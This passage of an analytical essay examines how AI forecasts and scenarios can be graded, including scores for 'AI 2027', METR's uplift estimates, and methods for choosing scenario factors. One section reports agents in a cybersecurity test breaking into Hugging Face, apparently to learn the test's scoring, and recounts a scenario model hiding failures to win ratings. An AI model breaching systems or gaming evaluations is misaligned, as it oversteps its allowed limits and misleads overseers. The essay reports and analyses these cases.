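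The choice of method could have decided whether a forecast was judged right. A trend that starts at 12 hours in February and doubles every four to seven months reaches about 19 to 27 hours by late June. The result of 11.3 hours would make that trend look too fast, and the result of 71 hours would make it look too slow. But both confidence intervals include the whole 19-to-27-hour range, so neither result contradicts the trend. A single model also may not be the most capable one available.

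Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a forecast about useful work, because an employer doesn't want a program that only appears to meet its specification. But this scoring may underestimate what the model could do if it followed the rules. Counting cheating as success measures something closer to skill at finding loopholes. A forecaster has to choose a scoring rule before the test and should also specify the testing setup, because METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat.

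A resolution rule could instead cancel any forecast whose source calls its own measurement unreliable. That would prevent arbitrary results, but it could bias the record. If the most capable models are the hardest to measure, the rule would remove the cases in which forecasts of rapid progress were most likely to come true. A better rule might require a second source. METR itself relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

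The source's independence matters too. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. A forecast that relies on such a source needs a rule for how to resolve it if the results are never published.

Social statistics carry the same risk. When LEAP asked experts to forecast the share of work hours assisted by generative AI, it told them that the current figure was about 2%. A later version of the same study gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Measured from that midpoint, the median forecast of 18% by 2030 is roughly a fourfold increase rather than a ninefold one. The employment forecast above therefore specifies which published estimate counts.

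### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can affect whether it comes true. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, which began as an observation about the growing number of components on computer chips. Chip companies then used it to plan their research, and Gordon Moore himself called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Predictions of rapid AI progress may similarly attract the investment that makes it possible. Forecasts may also prevent what they predict, for example if a warning of mass unemployment leads a government to subsidise jobs.

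A forecaster can reduce the problem by making the forecast conditional on what people do. The employment forecast could apply only if the American government introduces no large wage subsidy before 2030, and a second forecast could give the probability if it does. The two forecasts would also be more useful to policymakers, who could see how much difference the subsidy might make. Sarma and colleagues argue that governments have made too little use of forecasts partly because forecasts rarely show how decisions would change the outcome.

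Only one of the two conditions can occur, so nobody will ever be able to score the other forecast. This leaves the difference between the two forecasts untested, though it is what the government most wants to know. Forecasters can partly get around this by making similar pairs of forecasts for many countries or industries. If some introduce a subsidy and others don't, forecasters can eventually score both kinds of forecast, although those that introduce one may differ from the rest in other ways.

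Forecasts of global risks can be checked against only one case. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 a 0.08% chance if AI progress is slow and a 1% chance if it is rapid. If no catastrophe happens, both probabilities receive almost perfect Brier scores, which provide almost no evidence about whether the experts were right that rapid progress is more dangerous. Testing that belief requires forecasts of more frequent events that should also become more likely with rapid progress, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks that shut down a hospital or a power station.

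## How dated scenario claims have turned out

Few AI scenarios contain claims with dates, and most of those dates are still ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo has the longest record. He published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He later led the team that wrote *AI 2027*.

### A story written in 2021

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a post on LessWrong, grades the story's claims for 2022 to 2024. The grader listed every statement that could reasonably count as a prediction and gave each one 2 points if clearly right, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if clearly wrong.

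| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The post's own totals, 8 ambiguous and 6 wrong, don't add up to its 35 predictions. The grader spent about an hour on the scores and relied mostly on intuition. The grader changed several scores after Eli Lifland, who later co-authored *AI 2027*, commented on a draft.

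The number of gradable claims also depends on who counts them. The list includes both "the hype is building" and an estimate of how many computing operations the largest training run would use. When the grader had a language model repeat the exercise for 2022 and 2023, the model found two predictions that the grader had missed. Its scores differed from the grader's by an average of 0.75 points on the two-point scale. The model couldn't search the web, so many of these differences may be due to its mistakes.

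Kokotajlo's hit rate of 54% is hard to interpret without a comparison. State of AI Report's *Predictions* lists 59 forecasts from the 2018 to 2024 editions of an annual industry review. By the review's own grading, 31 were hits, 8 were partial hits and 20 were misses, which gives a hit rate of 53%. The similar rates don't show that the two forecasters were equally good, because their forecasts differed in difficulty. The review's forecasts looked only twelve months ahead, while Kokotajlo's looked up to three years ahead. But many of the review's forecasts concerned unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, and none was as easy as predicting hype.

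Kokotajlo's technical claims seemed to the grader to have done better than his social ones. Collier (2026) went through the story with him in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had expected chatbots to lead to models that write notes to themselves while working on a problem, and then to groups of agents that check one another's work. All of this happened roughly on schedule. He was wrong about how quickly companies would build chip factories and about how they would train agents, which he thought would involve games such as Diplomacy.

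Kokotajlo's largest social error was predicting that AI-driven persuasion and censorship would split the internet into separate systems for rival ideological groups by 2026. He told Collier that he had probably been wrong, but that the effect of propaganda might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing. Nobody can rule this out, because the story included no observable measure of the effect. He underestimated chatbot adoption, predicting that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026. He now puts the number in the billions.

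### *AI 2027* as a percentage of its pace

Kokotajlo and colleagues said they aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*, so it is fair to grade the scenario on its dates. They have done so themselves by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario. For example, if a benchmark score rises from 40 to 60 in six months in the scenario but takes twelve months to do so in reality, real progress is at 50% of the scenario's pace.

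The calculation is less clear when the real figure hasn't yet reached the predicted one. Suppose a scenario has revenue growing from $10 billion to $40 billion in a year, and real revenue reaches $20 billion. Revenue has achieved a third of the predicted growth if counted in dollars, but half if counted in doublings. Both measures are valid, so a grader should choose one before seeing the result.

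AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) graded 15 numerical predictions and put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Subject | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, in mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
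| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% comes from averaging the predictions within each category and then averaging across categories, which gives 58% to 66% depending on the type of average. A simple mean of the 15 predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. These are higher because seven of the predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The forecasters reasonably prefer the lower category figure because they were less sure about what AI could do with a given amount of computing power than about how much there would be.

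METR's 80% time horizon rose at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the forecasters' timelines model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. The 0.66 figure is the better test of the published forecast because readers saw the erroneous curve in April 2025.

In July 2026 the authors revised the overall figure to "more like 75%", and in August the AI Futures Project put it at 70% to 90%. But the August grading left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor SWE-bench result, and the late-2025 computing predictions, most of which had done well. Some of the change may therefore come from grading a different set of questions. The authors' largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in a survey of public concerns. They wonder whether they should have picked a better measure, a reasonable doubt that would have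 been more convincing if they had raised it before the prediction failed.

The percentage excludes events without a number. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and makes computing power a priority. The authors call that part of the story "more of a miss" because they have seen no sign of consolidation. They were closer on the technical gap, predicting about six months against their current estimate of seven.

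The percentage also assumes that the scenario is right about everything except its speed. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors give the same range, then move it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

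This stretching works only if AI eventually speeds up its own development as the scenario describes. Progress could continue at 90% of the scenario's pace until the end of 2026 and then follow a completely different course. A links post on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of co-author Scott Alexander, likewise argues that early successes are weak evidence for the later predictions, which depend on a disputed theory.

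### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The scenario depends on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, objected that the average score of 65% was misleading because the claim about uplift scored only 17%. Claims about benchmark scores and data centres, which matter less to the argument, had raised the average.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the 17% was misleading. They had overestimated uplift in early 2025, before METR's trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers, and then compared a new estimate for early 2026 with that inflated starting point.

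Correcting the starting estimate can greatly change how much progress is measured. In an invented example, the authors estimate uplift at 1.15 and predict that it will reach 1.45 a year later. They then learn that it was really 1.0 at the start and has reached 1.2. Uplift has risen by 0.05 from the original estimate, which is 17% of the predicted 0.30 increase, but by 0.20 from the corrected one, which is 67%.

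The reply is right about the rate of growth, but the original estimate of the starting level was also a claim about the world, and it was wrong in the direction that favoured the scenario. Nobody can observe uplift directly, so both the old and new estimates were educated guesses.

Better evidence became available later in 2026. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed, based on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval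 of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If so, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and would by itself have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That is less than a doubling, so METR's central estimate doesn't contradict Anthropic's September finding, though the estimate's uncertainty range extends well above 2. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

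*AI 2027* put uplift at 1.9 by the end of 2026, but that figure covers only software research, whereas METR measured the overall improvement in Anthropic's models. If growing computing power had supplied half of the earlier progress and AI sped up only the other half, software research would have to run at 2.4 times its old speed to raise the overall pace to 1.7. On this assumption, software research is faster than the scenario predicted. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the AI Futures Project's November update, which puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027* if METR is right.

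That condition may not hold. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further cautions from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

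Naam's conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, based on data from real work inside OpenAI, is much less dramatic. From June to October 2026, the length of research task that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* implies. Both conclusions could be right, because Naam used little or no data from Anthropic and METR's index leaves out the messy tasks that he considers most important. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on well-defined problems while AI remains much less useful for open-ended research.

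In less than a year, graders moved *AI 2027*'s claim about uplift from 17% of the predicted pace to five months ahead of schedule. AI improved during that time, but the graders also switched from guessing about productivity to using one company's benchmark index. *AI 2027* gave no rule for resolving the claim, so its supporters and critics can each choose the measure that suits them.

The acceleration in benchmark trends also surprised Kokotajlo and Lifland. Kokotajlo had given it a probability of only about 4%, and Lifland's median date for an AI system that can take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027. If METR is right, their original scenario may have been more accurate on this point than the longer timelines they adopted after publishing it.

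### *AI as Normal Technology* by the same standard

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contains no series of dated values, so nobody can calculate a percentage of pace for it. The table lists the clearest claims from the essay and from their later article with Kokotajlo's team.

| Claim | Deadline | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029 | End of 2028 | Open |
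| The world will look much the same in early 2029 as in late 2025 | Early 2029 | Open, with no agreed measure |
| If someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, the normal technology view has failed | Late 2035 | Open |
| People will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years | 2075 | Open, but could fail earlier |
| AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests | None | Disputed |
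| AI could outscore people on all of the listed benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | None that binds | Cannot fail, since it states only a possibility |

None of the essay's dated claims has come due, so it has no hits or misses to compare with those of *AI 2027*. Its general claim that AI will transform the economy over decades also cannot be proved wrong soon. Narayanan and Kapoor would not regard the missing dates as an oversight, because they think people can usefully anticipate only the next stage of a technology. But because the essay predicted few events, readers cannot tell which account has predicted events better.

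Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about persuasion has been challenged the most. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. This is evidence against a general human advantage in persuasion, but it doesn't quite refute the claim, which is about persuading people to act against their own interests. Giving to charity isn't clearly against the giver's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor also now say that they meant people equipped with AI tools.

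The two teams may now disagree about the first claim in the table, which both accepted in 2025. After METR's report, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. That is close to what the joint article meant by strong AGI. If Narayanan and Kapoor still consider strong AGI unlikely before 2029, the teams disagree, and events will settle the question within about two years.

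### The incidents and pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported that month.

*AI 2027* anticipated AI's hacking ability but not the attack. In its section on late 2025, training makes a model good at hacking, and the model hides evidence of failure in a few staged demonstrations to get better ratings. The second detail is fairly close to the motive METR described. When the authors graded this section in early 2026, they thought AI was very good at helping people hack but were unsure how well it could hack alone. The attack resolved much of that uncertainty. In the story, a safety team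 discovers in January 2027 that a model could escape and copy itself if it wanted to, but there is no mass break-in by agents in mid-2026.

One of the story's two endings does include a slowdown, but it happens in late 2027, when AI already does most of the research. OpenAI's pause came more than a year earlier and lasted two weeks. If that pause counts as a successful prediction, almost any interruption in training would too.

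Narayanan and Kapoor give no dates for incidents or pauses in their essay. They argue that monitoring, limited access and ordinary security can keep AI under control. The break-in could be evidence against this, because agents escaped an environment meant to contain them. It could also support the essay's advice, if better security would have stopped the agents. To make the claim testable, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to specify how often well-secured systems must fail to show that the strategy doesn't work.

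### Capabilities and social effects

Forecasters have often underestimated what AI would be able to do. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against the previous 18 months. Superforecasters were among those who underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd also judged his own March 2025 forecasts for the end of 2026 to be too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the median member of its expert panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

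The errors went in both directions. Respondents to AI Digest's 2025 survey expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year, but the best system reached 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. In its analysis of the survey, Epoch AI says respondents overshot on benchmarks, but it doesn't think forecasters as a whole should change their views much because of it. Todd's later period includes the rapid gains of 2026, which may explain much of the difference.

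Business adoption has moved more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms telling the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, or half a percentage point a month. At that rate, the share would reach half in early 2031. The figure counts a firm that uses AI once a fortnight the same as one that has reorganised around it, so AI companies' revenue can grow much faster than the share if existing customers use AI more heavily.

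Revenue has kept up with the projections in *AI 2027*, while the Census figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations adapt slowly. However, Narayanan and Kapoor never said how large a share of firms would have to be using AI to contradict that view.

The evidence on jobs is harder still to interpret. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, did not find widespread job losses, but they found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. It is unclear how much of this gap is due to AI, because technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. *AI 2027* predicts turmoil in the job market for junior software engineers in late 2026. The gap is consistent with that prediction, but "turmoil" has no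 defined threshold, and a hiring slump with another cause would look much the same.

### What so few records can show about the two routes

*AI 2027* is the best available test of the deductive route, because it derives many of its early figures from explicit trends. Those figures mostly overestimated the pace of progress but got its direction roughly right. This supports extending trends in AI capabilities for a year or two, but gives much less support to the theory of research feedback, which so far has only METR's disputed estimate in its favour. The 2021 story belongs to neither route, since Kokotajlo wrote it by imagining a plausible next step for each year.

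The dialectical route has no comparable record. Its clearest product is the joint article, whose earliest claims come due at the end of 2028 and in early 2029. Preferring the deductive route based on results so far would therefore mean favoring it because its claims came due sooner.

Outside grading of other scenarios adds little evidence. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, covers eight major predictions. The grader judged three to be on track, two open, two too early to grade and one wrong (that open-source models would fade). They also published what evidence would reverse each verdict, which few others have done. But the essay relies on many of the same trends as *AI 2027*, so its successes are not independent evidence that the method works.

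The graded records may also be unusually good. People went back to *What 2026 Looks Like* partly because it had done well, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* used its success to recommend the new scenario. If 50 people had written such stories in 2021 and each had an independent 5% chance of doing this well by luck, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%. Nobody knows how many people wrote such stories, but a fair test would have to pick the writers before the results came in and grade all of them.

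## Testing whether the right factors were chosen

A team can write consistent scenarios and make accurate forecasts but still leave out the factor that decides the outcome. Suppose a health ministry writes scenarios in 2026 about AI systems that read medical scans. It considers the systems' accuracy, their price and how far radiologists trust them, and makes eight forecasts about these factors, each with a probability of 0.9. By 2030 all eight have come true, which gives an excellent average Brier score of 0.01. But hardly any hospital uses the systems, because insurers refuse to cover mistakes the systems make. The ministry had expected hospitals to use them widely, so it has trained too few radiologists.

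The ministry's mistake was leaving insurers out when it judged which factors were relevant. The score couldn't reveal this because nobody had asked a question about insurers. Checking such a judgement requires other evidence, such as whether a second team would have made the same choice, or whether the ministry would have planned differently if it had considered insurers.

### How often anyone checks

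Barnett and colleagues reviewed the use of scenarios in computing research by searching ten years of publications in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists. They kept 59 papers and recorded who wrote the scenarios, who evaluated them, what they contained and how much say participants had. They did not record whether anyone tested the choice of factors, so we can't tell from their review how many papers included such a test. The omission suggests that these tests aren't a standard part of the method.

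Participants can informally check whether the right factors were chosen if they are free to change what the scenarios are about. In 21 of the papers, participants only ranked or commented on material that others had prepared. Someone asked to rank five risks of a chatbot, for example, can't easily report that the most important risk is missing from the list. In 13 papers participants could alter the researchers' options, in 17 they helped create the scenarios, and in five they had the final say.

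Ten of the papers set out to anticipate threats, and Barnett and colleagues found that they tended to follow the "hot topic" of the year. A 2019 paper dealt with smart-home devices, three from 2022 and 2023 with augmented or virtual reality, and four from 2024 with AI. Studying technologies that are spreading makes sense, but researchers who choose this way will miss threats from technologies that few people are discussing.

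Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *The Scenario Planning Paradox*, argue that scholars' complaints about scenario planning have made its problems worse. Scholars routinely begin papers by repeating two verdicts from the early 2000s, that scenario theory is "dismal" and that the methods are in "chaos", and then add to the clutter with another theory or classification of methods. Spaniol and Rowland suggest that the field should either accept this variety as valuable or stop adding to it and test which theories and methods work. Accepting the variety would not help a government decide whether its AI scenarios include the right factors.

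Many scenario projects would be hard for outsiders to test. Antonio Martelli, a critic quoted by Spaniol and Rowland, noted that most scenario studies belong to the client who paid for them, so other researchers can't review them. Thomas Chermack, also quoted there, observed that some projects had failed remarkably and that there had been little effort to find out why. Much of the published evidence comes from practitioners describing their own work.

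Cairns and Wright, in *Making scenario interventions matter*, cite an analysis of 23 participatory projects from 2003 to 2014. It found evidence that only two had effects more than a year after completion. This doesn't show that the other 21 chose the wrong factors. A farming community might identify exactly what threatens its livelihood but fail to persuade the officials who control the water supply. A project might also choose the wrong factors and still have lasting effects, because it persuaded people to prepare for the wrong thing.

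Wright, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Improving scenario methodology*, introduce 18 papers for a journal issue. They had invited studies comparing different scenario methods, but most of the papers they describe use case studies, often to illustrate a proposed improvement. At least one paper examines a scenario project that researchers had hoped would move Tasmania away from established economic habits. The project achieved less than they expected, so they analysed the reasons and redesigned the procedure.

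### Repeating the selection

An organisation can test how much a selection depends on who made it by asking a second team to repeat the work. The second team needs the same question and the same list of candidates but must not see the first team's choices. Suppose each team picks five factors from a list of 20. If both picked at random, each of the first team's five would have a 5/20 chance of being among the second team's, so the expected number in common would be

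5 × 5/20 = 1.25.

The table gives the probability of each possible overlap if the teams choose at random.

| Factors in common | Probability by chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19.4% |
| 1 | 44.0% |
| 2 | 29.3% |
| 3 | 6.8% |
| 4 | 0.5% |
| 5 | Less than 0.01% |

Two shared factors would therefore be weak evidence of agreement, while four would be strong evidence. A statistic called Cohen's kappa puts such results on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For two teams that share three of their five factors, it is

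(3 − 1.25) / (5 − 1.25) ≈ 0.47.

Barnett and colleagues applied this test to their own relevance judgements. Two of them screened abstracts in rounds of 50 until their agreement on which papers belonged in the review reached a kappa of 0.94, and one of them then screened the remaining 355 alone. Scenario teams will probably agree less, because it is easier to judge whether a paper is about scenarios than whether trade unions will shape the use of AI in 2035.

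Teams will also agree on some factors just because they are obvious. If every team is bound to pick AI capability and regulation, two teams that choose their other three factors at random from the remaining 18 will share 2 + 3 × 3/18 = 2.5 factors on average. An organiser can include the obvious factors automatically and compare only the rest.

Comparing published AI scenarios is a rough version of this test. The Government Office for Science and CFG both chose factors for AI capability, access to models and international cooperation, but only the Government Office included adoption and labour displacement. The two organisations were answering different questions, so the difference doesn't show that either made a mistake.

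Even perfect agreement between two teams of AI policy researchers wouldn't prove that they chose the right factors, because both may have overlooked the same thing. The test is more informative if the teams have different backgrounds, for example engineers on one and nurses and hospital managers on the other. Each team should also write its own list before seeing a common one, since nobody can select a factor missing from the list. A factor that only one team thinks of may be a mistake or the test's most useful result, and the teams can find out which by adding it to the scenarios.

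### Dropping and adding factors

A factor matters to a decision if including it changes which option is best. Suppose a labour ministry can spend $20,000 per displaced office worker on either retraining or a direct payment. Retraining raises the worker's later earnings by $60,000 if the new occupation survives, and by nothing if AI soon takes it over too. The ministry's scenarios vary how quickly AI displaces office workers but assume the new occupations survive, so retraining looks better in all of them.

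Now the ministry adds the survival of the new occupation as a factor. If its probability is p, retraining is worth more than the payment when

p × 60,000 > 20,000,

or when p is greater than one third. If the ministry's advisers put the probability between 0.6 and 0.9, the new factor makes the stories richer but leaves the choice unchanged. If their estimates run from 0.1 to 0.9, the ministry left out something that could reverse its decision.

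A team can test whether a factor is needed by dropping it, which means holding it at one value and checking whether the team would still give the same advice. The team has to say which value it chose, because holding AI progress at "slow" may lead to different advice from holding it at "fast". It should also try dropping related factors together. If a set includes both the supply of computer chips and the computing power available for training, dropping only one may change nothing because the other still represents most of its influence, and the team could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

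Outsiders could run some of these tests on CFG's scenarios by putting back the factors it cut, one at a time, and seeing whether its policy advice still held.

These tests can't find a factor that nobody has thought of. Working backwards from a failure is one way to look for such factors. Wright and colleagues describe a study of energy scenarios in which Kishita and colleagues began with a collapse in energy supply, traced the chains of events that could cause it, and asked workshop participants how to interrupt them. A team planning for AI in hospitals could start from a year in which no hospital uses it and list every possible cause, which would probably include insurance.

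### Letting a computer search for the factors that matter

When many factors are uncertain, there are too many combinations to test by hand, so RAND researchers Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert developed a method called *scenario discovery*. Analysts start with a proposed policy and a computer model of its effects, and define what would count as failure. They run the model hundreds or thousands of times with different values for the uncertain factors. An algorithm then searches for a simple description of the runs in which the policy failed, and that description becomes the scenario.

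In an invented example, a government sets up a fund to support people who lose their jobs to AI, and the policy fails if the fund runs out before 2035. The analysts vary six factors over 1,000 runs, and the fund runs out in 200 of them. The algorithm finds that most failures occur when half of employers adopt AI within four years and displaced workers take more than nine months to find new jobs. Both conditions hold in 180 runs, and the fund runs out in 150 of those.

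Analysts judge such a description partly by its *coverage*, which is the share of all failures that it includes, and its *density*, which is the share of the runs it describes that are failures:

coverage = 150 / 200 = 75%

density = 150 / 180 ≈ 83%.

The fund runs out in only 50 of the other 820 runs, or about 6%. The government could therefore write its scenarios around the speed of adoption and the time it takes to find work, and give less attention to the other four factors. These percentages depend on how the analysts chose the values for each run, so they are not probabilities of failure in the real world. The analysts should also check the description on a fresh batch of runs, because an algorithm that tries many descriptions may find one that fits by chance.

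The two-axis matrix also ends with two factors, but planners choose them by judgement before they consider any particular policy. Scenario discovery selects them afterwards, by their effect on that policy, so a different pair might matter if the government doubled the size of the fund.

The method can rank only factors that are in the model. Analysts could apply it to Epoch AI's *GATE* model, for example, to learn which economic assumptions determine whether a policy works. But it could not show the importance of the organised resistance that Jedlička found missing from other accounts unless the model included that resistance. A factor will also look unimportant if the analysts vary it too little. If the share of employers adopting AI varies only between 40% and 45% across runs, adoption will seem to have hardly any effect on the fund.

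### Going back to old scenario sets

After the period a scenario set covers has ended, reviewers can ask what decided the outcome and look for that factor in the team's records. They need the original long list of factors as well as the finished scenarios, because missing a factor entirely is a different mistake from listing it and then cutting it.

CFG listed a public backlash against AI but cut it because it was "upstream" of factors such as an international safety agreement. Suppose voters in several countries force their governments to ban AI from schools and hospitals, but no international agreement follows. CFG would have identified the right factor but misjudged its effects, so the remedy would be to require better evidence for such causal claims before cutting a factor. If the decisive factor had never been listed, stricter rules for cutting would not have helped, and the team would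 have needed to consult different people.

A factor missing from the scenarios will look obvious to reviewers who know what happened. Every scenario set leaves out thousands of things, and almost any surprise will have been among them. A fairer test is for one person to write down what decided the outcome before seeing the scenarios, and for another to check whether the team's original list of factors included it. Lists that other teams made in the same year are also worth checking, because if none of them included the factor, its omission is weaker evidence about the team's judgement.

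A narrow set of scenarios can do harm. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, cite Nancy Kanwisher's finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, even though such an attack was very unlikely. Preparing for it meant keeping weapons on hair-trigger alert and designing decision procedures for speed, which Kanwisher argued made an accidental launch more likely. Nobody could have discovered this problem by checking whether the scenarios came true, since no nuclear war followed.

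Reviewers can also compare many current scenario sets to find missing factors before the outcome is known. Wright and colleagues describe a study by Samadi and colleagues, which found that recent global energy scenarios paid little attention to lifestyle changes other than transport choices and rarely considered cooler rooms or shared household appliances. If many teams leave out the same factor, another team that repeats the selection may well leave it out too.

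### How scenarios affect the people who use them

Several of these tests require people to imagine futures they had not considered, which can change how likely those futures seem. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied this effect in his book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to a summary by Econlib (2006), an economics website, he asked experts to work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, their probabilities for Canada added up to 158% on average.

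The experts had also raised their probabilities for events that never happened, so their forecasts became less accurate. Open-minded experts who specialised in the country concerned were affected most, while those committed to a single theory tended to dismiss the stranger scenarios. Tetlock argues this happened because a vague possibility becomes more convincing when it is broken into specific, vivid steps, and people then find it hard to keep the alternatives in mind.

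Testing a factor by writing a story about it will make the factor seem more important, whether or not it is. A team can limit this effect by asking for the probabilities of all outcomes together and checking the total. If the total is 158%, dividing every figure by 1.58 brings it back to 100% and reduces a probability of 40% to about 25%. However, this recovers the original judgements only if the exercise inflated all of them by the same proportion.

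Other experiments measured how scenarios affect confidence, with conflicting results. In 1993 Schoemaker asked business students to forecast figures such as profit margins and market shares and to give a range around each forecast. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which means they had become less confident. He suggested that the method uses one bias to correct another, because people find detailed stories too believable, and believing several different ones makes them less sure of their original forecast.

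Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite in 1996. They had psychology undergraduates forecast matters such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over five decades, and those who had read scenarios were more confident than the control group. Schoemaker had no control group, and his students knew more about their subjects, so the two results may not conflict. Neither a rise nor a fall in confidence shows better judgement by itself, because a wider range is an improvement only if the earlier one was too narrow.

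Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, tested professionals instead of students. They ran three workshops at which transport executives, planners and other experts assessed American freight projects over a 30-year horizon. The experts gave recommendations before their workshop and again after hearing how the projects had fared in every scenario. In the first two workshops, they also gave recommendations in between, after working in a group on one scenario.

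| Host | What the experts judged | Pairs of judgements | Change after seeing all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| State transport department | 16 investments | 343 | 55% of judgements changed, but overall confidence did not |
| Ocean port | 15 investments | 285 | 69% changed, and average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4% |
| Federal transport agency | Strategies for 13 kinds of infrastructure | 351 | Support for the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50% |

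The experts' opinions tended to change in the direction their assigned scenario suggested. At the port, when the project proved useful in an expert's scenario, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. When the project proved wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed their judgements about half as often as average.

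The workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have changed as many minds. Phadnis and colleagues also used the votes of the experts who worked on each scenario to classify projects as useful or wasteful, so they were partly comparing the experts' opinions with those same experts' votes. The 351 pairs of judgements at the federal agency came from only 27 people, which makes the result less certain than 351 independent pairs would.

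Despite these weaknesses, the experiment is a reason to worry about the choice of factors. The organisers assigned experts to scenarios at random within each type of organisation, and the scenario an expert received seems to have influenced which projects they recommended. If so, a team that leaves out a factor may change its users' decisions without telling them it made a choice.

A further experiment could measure this directly by randomly assigning labour officials to three groups. One would receive the Government Office's AI scenarios, another would receive CFG's, and the third would discuss AI for the same length of time without scenarios. All the officials would then divide the same budget between retraining, computing power and AI safety. If the first two groups chose different budgets, the scenarios would have made a difference, and researchers could add labour displacement to CFG's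 set to see whether that factor was responsible. The experiment would show how much the selection of factors influences officials, but not which selection is right.

### Scenario scrutiny

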